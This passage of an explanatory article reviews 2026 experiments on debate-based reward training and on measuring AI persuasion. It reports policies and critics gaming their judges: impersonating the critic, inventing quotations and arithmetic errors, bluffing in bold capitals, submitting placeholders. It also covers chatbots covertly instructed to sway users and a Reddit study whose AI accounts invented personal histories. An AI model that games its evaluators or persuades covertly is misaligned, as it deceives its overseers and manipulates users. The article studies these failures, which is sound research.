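In one of these problems, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 is finished by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The policy assumed that letter 9 would be typed first after lunch, and got 128. But the secretary could have typed letter 9 before lunch, or could receive it after typing some of the others, so the correct answer is 704. The policy wrote "Bob can't find flaws" in its answer (Bob is the critic,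 though this run had none), and the judge accepted the answer.

In the debate runs, the policy stopped impersonating the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty. The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as by asking whether a number had to be real or could be complex, but this rarely won a majority of the votes. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it hardly ever did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions.

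### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues then made the judge much weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem by itself. Training against this judge alone led to reward hacking very quickly. Adding a critic slowed it, and letting the proposer answer the critic slowed it further. With a rebuttal, accuracy under the weak judge nearly matched accuracy under the normal judge with a critic alone. Rebuttals didn't help the normal judge, apparently because a single criticism already kept it accurate enough.

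Supporters can take this as a sign that longer debates help weaker judges, as the theory predicts. But the speeches don't look much like the honest arguments the theory describes. When the debate consisted of a single criticism, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and it put its claims in bold and capitals. When the proposer could reply, the proposer used the same style and added accusations. The judge nevertheless focused more on the mathematics after hearing both sides.

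In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers and disguise the mistakes. It did so at first, but training for the judge's approval gradually overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. When the researchers also told the weak judge's critic to mislead the judge, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge kept accepting its claims, but the proposer's accuracy still rose about as much as with an ordinary critic.

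That result is strange if a debate works only when the judge finds the truth. Another experiment from 2026 had the same result, but stronger.

### Better answers from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with this smaller project, which trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as proposer and critic. The project used the harder problems from MATH, an established set of competition questions, and its main judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The share of correct proposals rose during training and ended between the results for the judge alone and for the true answers, but the judge also rejected more and more correct proposals.

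The critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In the longer version of the debate, it first said the proposal looked correct, then attacked it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. When the Qwen3 model itself was the judge, this behavior developed more slowly and did less damage.

A proposer can learn from a judge like this because group-relative training depends only on differences between rewards. In the invented example, the judge fooled by the critic accepts 20% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones. Right answers therefore get a higher average reward, so training still makes them more probable. The proposer would stop learning only if the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything.

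Training also seems to have removed one benefit of untrained critics. In the three model pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that a critic cut the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 points and barely changed its rejection of right ones.

The two training projects differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why one judge held up and the other didn't.

| | Google DeepMind | Smaller project |
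|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Largely solved by the starting policy |
| Policy's private reasoning | Normal | Restricted to 768 tokens |
| Critic's length | 50 to 150 words | Several hundred words |
| Judge's accuracy | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Fell sharply with the weaker judge |

Kenton and colleagues point to the easy problems. If most proposals are right, the critic has few real mistakes to find, and inventing some is the quickest way to a higher reward. The smaller project's main debate results also come from only one training run per set-up. The length of the critiques probably matters too, because the DeepMind critic also overpowered the judge until the researchers limited how long its critiques could be.

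### Why the critic has a word limit

In Kenton and colleagues' first debates, the critic had no length limit. Its objections grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The researchers then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and deducted more from the critic's reward the further it went over. All three limits kept training stable. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy held up.

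The researchers now think that debate training with current models will produce a critic that hacks the judge unless something restrains it, which is a large concession to the sceptics. Irving and colleagues' original proposal relied on the opponent to expose misleading arguments, but these researchers had to restrict the critic from outside the debate.

A short criticism can be enough for a judge to reject a wrong solution. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the proposer claimed to have found the smallest possible value of an expression. The critic replied that no set of positive numbers could produce that value. Checking this objection was much easier than solving the problem, and the judge correctly rejected the solution.

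But some errors take longer to explain, and a word limit cuts careful explanations as readily as padding. A hundred words is plenty to say that a statistic about tooth loss is false, but it may not be enough to explain why a letter that sounds kind would embarrass this particular friend, which might require a history of the friendship. The limit therefore favours quick objections, and a bluff often takes fewer words than a subtle point.

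The researchers also tested whether the critic could learn to persuade the judge of the truth. They froze the proposer and used an answer key to reward the critic whenever the judge correctly accepted or rejected the solution. The critic improved only slowly. It learned well when rewarded for its own correct verdicts, so it could tell good solutions from bad ones but had trouble getting the judge to agree. The researchers suspect the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy.

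### Choosing among thousands of debates

It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on training the critic. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a way to find out with fewer resources. They generated many debates about each problem and selected the winners, as in best-of-*n* sampling, instead of updating a model.

For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. These roughly 52,500 texts cost about $500 per problem. After reading the arguments, a smaller Qwen model estimated the probability that each solution was correct. A program then imitated a strong critic by picking, for each solution, the critique that lowered this estimate most, and a strong proposer by picking the solution whose estimate was still highest.

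An invented example shows what the critic can change.

| Solution | Judge alone | After a typical critique | After the harshest of ten critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right but plainly explained | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Wrong but confidently explained | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Without a critique, the judge would pick the wrong solution. A typical critique is enough to make it pick the right one, and the harshest critique leads to the same choice with a wider gap.

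The real results followed this pattern on 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, accuracy fell as the judge's top-rated solution was chosen from more candidates. Adding an ordinary critic removed that effect. Rebuttals raised accuracy further in programming and puzzles but lowered it for the proofs. Picking the harshest critique instead of an ordinary one made no significant difference overall, though 28 problems may be too few to detect a small benefit.

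A follow-up analysis suggests that extra critiques help mainly through averaging. Averaging the judge's estimates over many ordinary critiques raised accuracy a good deal. Searching the same number of critiques for the most damaging one added little, except in programming debates with rebuttals. If this also holds in training, a developer might get most of the benefit from an untrained critic, which has no incentive to bluff.

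Preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues suggest the opposite. Training with a frozen critic gave results similar to or worse than training with the judge alone, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The two findings may be compatible. A proposer learns nothing when solutions are chosen from a fixed set, but during training it has thousands of steps to learn what a frozen critic overlooks. In the biography experiments by Wu and colleagues, the writer model did learn to get past a frozen critic.

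One of Arcadia Alignment's debates also shows that a critic can win for the wrong reason. The problem involved random moves between connected points. In a simple case, a token starts in the middle of three points in a row and moves to a neighbouring point at random. It takes 5 moves on average to visit both ends, because the first move always reaches one end, the second returns to the middle, and reaching the other end from there takes three more moves on average.

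The proposer's formula gave 6. A weak critic wrongly calculated that 6 was correct, and the judge put the solution's chance of being right at 59%. A stronger critic said the answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The solution was wrong, so the judge's verdict was right and the proposer got a useful signal. But the stronger critic earned its reward with false arithmetic, which training on this result would have reinforced.

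### From mathematics to letters

All these findings depend on an answer key. Without one, nobody can count the right answers a judge rejects, which is needed to calculate the judge's MCC. A developer training a model to write letters would see the critic winning more often, but wouldn't know whether the critic had become better at finding real faults or at inventing them.

The key problem may also be worse outside mathematics. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one when there is no objective answer. They also found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. Their explanation is that a judge may have the same weakness on every question, while each question needs its own mathematics. Letters are at least as varied as mathematics problems, so learning a phrase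 that always impresses the judge could be much easier than learning how to write to different people.

Debate may work better on prose than it did in the DeepMind experiment. There, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. Even if the critic exposed a faulty step, the judge might still have had to solve the problem to find out whether the answer was right. A false statistic in a letter is itself a fault, so a judge who can confirm the objection doesn't need to work out anything else.

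Questions of taste can't be checked this way. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each reply, giving seven votes to reply B with the false statistic removed and five to the plainer reply A. A trained critic then argues that B's offer to come along to the dentist treats the friend like a child, and that A is a little cold. If B loses four votes and A loses one, A wins by four votes to three. The critic has found a real fault if the friend hates being fussed over, but has misled the judge if the friend would have loved the company. The debate and the reward are the same either way.

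Carro and colleagues ran their 2025 debates on subjective questions partly because they worried that poor rewards on such questions could make a model more biased or more likely to flatter.

Training experiments on open-ended tasks are still rare. The closest is probably *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to propose ideas for computer-science research. Two copies of a larger model, gpt-oss-120B, discuss each idea, and a third reads their discussion and gives a reward of 1 or 0. None of the three is updated during training or rewarded for winning, so there is no incentive to bluff.

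They also have something close to an answer key, because each research question comes from a published paper and the reward depends on whether the new idea matches that paper's method. The researchers chose this reward because language models are better at recognising similarity than originality. Under it, a brilliant idea that nobody has published would earn nothing.

The policy still learned to exploit an earlier version of the judge. It wrote a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge, which was given the real paper's summary, filled in the missing idea while reasoning, found that it matched the summary, and gave the full reward.

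Discussion made the judge stricter. On 177 examples labelled by seven experts, 85% of the ideas a single judge accepted were good. In the two-analyst version, all the accepted ideas were good, but it accepted only 30% of the good ideas. That is at most 53 ideas, so the perfect score is based on a fairly small number. Adding another critic and analyst to a larger version of the panel made it reject more good ideas, which fits the pattern in mathematics.

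Experts then rated ideas for 30 unsolved research questions from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2.83 | 3.43 |
| Feasibility | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Effectiveness | 2.93 | 3.38 |

These ratings are encouraging because the experts judged the ideas directly instead of comparing them with a paper. But the trained model wrote ten ideas per question and submitted the one it picked as most novel, while the untrained model wrote only one. Some of the improvement, particularly in novelty, may come from selecting one idea out of ten. The ratings also don't show how much the discussion between the judges contributed, since the experts didn't rate ideas from a model trained with a single judge.

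A developer who wanted to try real debate training on letters could create a partial answer key, for example by adding a false statistic to some letters and leaving others factually sound. Throughout training, the developer could check whether the critic finds the planted errors and whether it persuades the judge that sound letters contain errors. This would catch a critic that bluffs about facts. It wouldn't help with the claim that an offer of company is condescending, because only the friend can say whether it is.

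## Does success with test listeners carry over to real life?

Training takes thousands of scores, so a developer who rewards a model for its effect on listeners has to measure that effect on listeners who are readily available. PROBE-RPO used a simulated listener, and the 2025 study of political persuasion in the UK used paid participants. The developer usually cares about the effect on other people, such as a busy voter or a friend who may not finish reading a letter.

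Supporters of scoring by effect think test listeners are a close enough substitute for real ones, because an argument that changes one mind will probably change others. Sceptics think test listeners are much easier to persuade than people in ordinary life, so a policy trained on them will learn only how to persuade an easy audience.

### Simulated listeners and human ones

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared the two step by step in 255 conversations, each between GPT-5 and a different person in the United States. The person rated a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 argued for the other side. In the standard version, people rated the claim again after each of GPT-5's four messages.

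The researchers grouped 84 people by how their ratings changed. About half barely changed their ratings. The rest moved a long way toward GPT-5's side early on, then moved partly back, and ended up 44 points closer to it on average.

The researchers then tested three simulated listeners. The first was a language model told to play the listener. The second was the same, except that its prompt also described how several related beliefs were connected. The third used a Bayesian network, in which a program kept a probability for each related belief, such as the belief that short videos reduce attention spans. A language model split each message into separate claims, the program raised or lowered the probabilities of the beliefs that each claim concerned, and a language model wrote the reply.

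For one claim, 76 people had also rated the related beliefs. The researchers gave the simulated listeners these people's starting beliefs, then compared the listeners' final beliefs with those of people who had started with similar beliefs. The errors are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Belief network | 0.143 |
| Language model with related beliefs in its prompt | 0.145 |
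| Plain language model | 0.145 |
| Another person with similar starting beliefs | 0.151 |

All four were off by about 15 points out of 100. The simulated listeners did slightly better than a real person, but Moore and colleagues treat these small differences as a pilot result. A listener can also do well on this measure without being realistic. Suppose three people's final ratings are 40, 50 and 60. Guessing 50 every time gives an average error of 6.7, while using one person's rating to predict another's gives 13.3.

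A second test separated the listeners much more clearly. The researchers wrote a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. It moved the two simpler listeners 8 and 10 points further than GPT-5 did, but moved the belief network 7 points less. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 left the plain language model's belief at 3 out of 100, while repetition took it from the same starting point to 92. The researchers assumed that people wouldn't fall for this. That seems reasonable, but they didn't test it, since their human participants only talked with GPT-5.

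Ranked against five leading models, the repeater came second with the plain listener, first with the listener that had extra information in its prompt, and last with the belief network. Training against either of the simpler listeners could therefore teach a policy to repeat itself. The belief network is safer but takes more work, because someone has to map the related beliefs for every claim. For the dentist letters, the map would need to include the fear of the drill, the cost, and anything else the friend hasn't mentioned.

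### Champion debaters and a £1 donation

Human listeners avoid these faults. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 listeners for *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. In three of the four experiments, listeners discussed a UK policy with an AI model or a person for about 14 minutes. The table shows how much further listeners' opinions moved than those of a control group that chatted about something non-political.

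| Persuader | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare. The coaching let 43 of them see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

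The AI models seem to have won largely by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. So a developer can't rely on human listeners to mark down reply B for its invented statistic about tooth loss.

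The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Listeners talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted the listeners again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their opinions after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Listeners from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

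### Eight weeks of unannounced persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during more ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial assistants, and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned the voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

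One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups also each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
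|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The hidden persuasion was hard to deliver. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. The topic's rarity explains only part of the gap. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that increase gives a shift of about 0.07 for the people it reached, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

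Timing probably explains some of the rest, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation straight away, while a remark about basic income might have been weeks old by the time they measured its effect. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. This comparison is rough because the researchers made it after seeing the data, and because membership of that group depended on people's own behaviour.

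Users also rated the chatbot with the hidden instruction as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that made its chatbot argue more forcefully might persuade more of the people who stayed but drive others away.

### Checking test scores against the world

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that persuasion offers a rare chance to check test scores against real life. Researchers usually have no outside evidence of whether scores mean much on "fuzzy" tasks, which have no simple check for success. Persuasion is fuzzy too, but its results should be visible in elections and public debate. If AI models really out-persuade the best humans, and every campaign can use them, there should be signs of it. Tadepalli looks for these signs and doesn't find them.

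The evidence comes mostly from the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this and lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7%, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on them had gained a real audience.

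The advertising figures are weak evidence about conversation, because an advertisement made with AI isn't a conversation and a party can lose for many reasons. The chatbot figures are more relevant, but they mainly show how few people took part. If 1.7% of voters reply and 15% of those stay for a long conversation, only about 2.6 in every thousand voters have one. Even if each conversation worked as well as the open one in the field experiment, the vote would shift by only about 0.05 percentage points. No poll or election result could reveal an effect that small, so the midterms can't show whether the conversations themselves worked.

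Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have already agreed to pay attention. Defenders of the experiments can accept this and still say that they correctly measure what happens once a conversation starts. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would be useful but would hardly transform politics.

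The field experiment doesn't contradict the laboratory results either, because it tested a different kind of persuasion. Its hidden arguments were brief remarks in conversations about something else. When participants had one long conversation about basic income, their opinions changed a lot, as in other experiments. In an extra test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to be positive about it. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later, which suggests that secrecy wasn't the main obstacle.

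Donating cost participants money, so the donations are a good reply to the concern that participants only report what researchers want to hear. But Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that decisions about fractions of a pound may not predict larger ones. The donors were also spending a bonus they had just received.

A convenient test can also underestimate a model. Linch describes a covert study in which researchers in Zurich used GPT-4o to post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The GPT-4o accounts did better than about 98% of real users, whereas the model had reached only about the 78th percentile when OpenAI had contractors rate similar arguments. However, the accounts invented personal histories, including one of surviving rape, and the forum's users had asked for arguments. Linch still gives more weight to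 how little AI persuasion seems to achieve in practice.

### What a score from willing listeners can stand for

A tenfold drop in effect between test and real life matters less in training than it does in politics. If every letter had a tenth of its measured effect in real life, the best letter would still be the best, and group-relative training would give the same advantages.

Differences are also large enough to measure with test listeners. In the field experiment, more than 2,500 people completed the final survey, but the effect was barely distinguishable from zero. Detecting that one hidden persuader was 20% better than another would take roughly 70,000 people at the same precision, so a developer can't use field experiments to get a reward for every answer.

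The main danger is that paid and unpaid readers rank the texts differently, which can happen when the features that persuade a paid reader put off an unpaid one. In the invented example below, a paid reader finishes every letter, but the friend and others like them don't.

| Letter | Finish it | Book if they finish | Bookings per 1,000 paid readers | Bookings per 1,000 ordinary readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
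| Reply A, 60 words | 90% | 5% | 50 | 45 |
| Reply B without the false claim, 180 words | 70% | 8% | 80 | 56 |
| 600 words of dental facts | 20% | 15% | 150 | 30 |

Training on paid readers would reinforce the 600-word letter most, although it gets the fewest bookings in ordinary life. There is some evidence for this kind of conflict. Velez and colleagues took users' messages to the chatbot and generated replies to them under each instruction, hidden and open. A reward model trained to predict people's preferences scored the openly persuasive replies 0.41 standard deviations lower. Long messages full of facts, which won in the experiments with debaters, may have the same problem.

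A developer could reduce the gap between test results and real life by letting test listeners leave without losing pay and counting an early exit as no effect. Asking listeners for their opinions again a month later would favour arguments with lasting effects. The developer could also test behaviour separately, because Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated. For their donation experiment, they told Claude to explain what each gift would achieve instead of giving it the general instruction that had worked best for changing opinions.

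Even a willing listener reacts differently in different settings. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports experiments in which people argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, apparently because they didn't expect to change its mind. Arguing makes people think of reasons for their own view, so those who argued less were easier to persuade. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people it could be persuaded, and when people received a message they couldn't answer. A policy trained in live chats might therefore learn methods that don't suit a letter.

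A score from willing listeners is most useful when the model will talk to people who are also willing, such as a client who has asked a counsellor for help drinking less. It is less useful for the dentist letter, because the friend has avoided the subject for two years and a paid reader's reaction can't show whether the friend would read past the first line.
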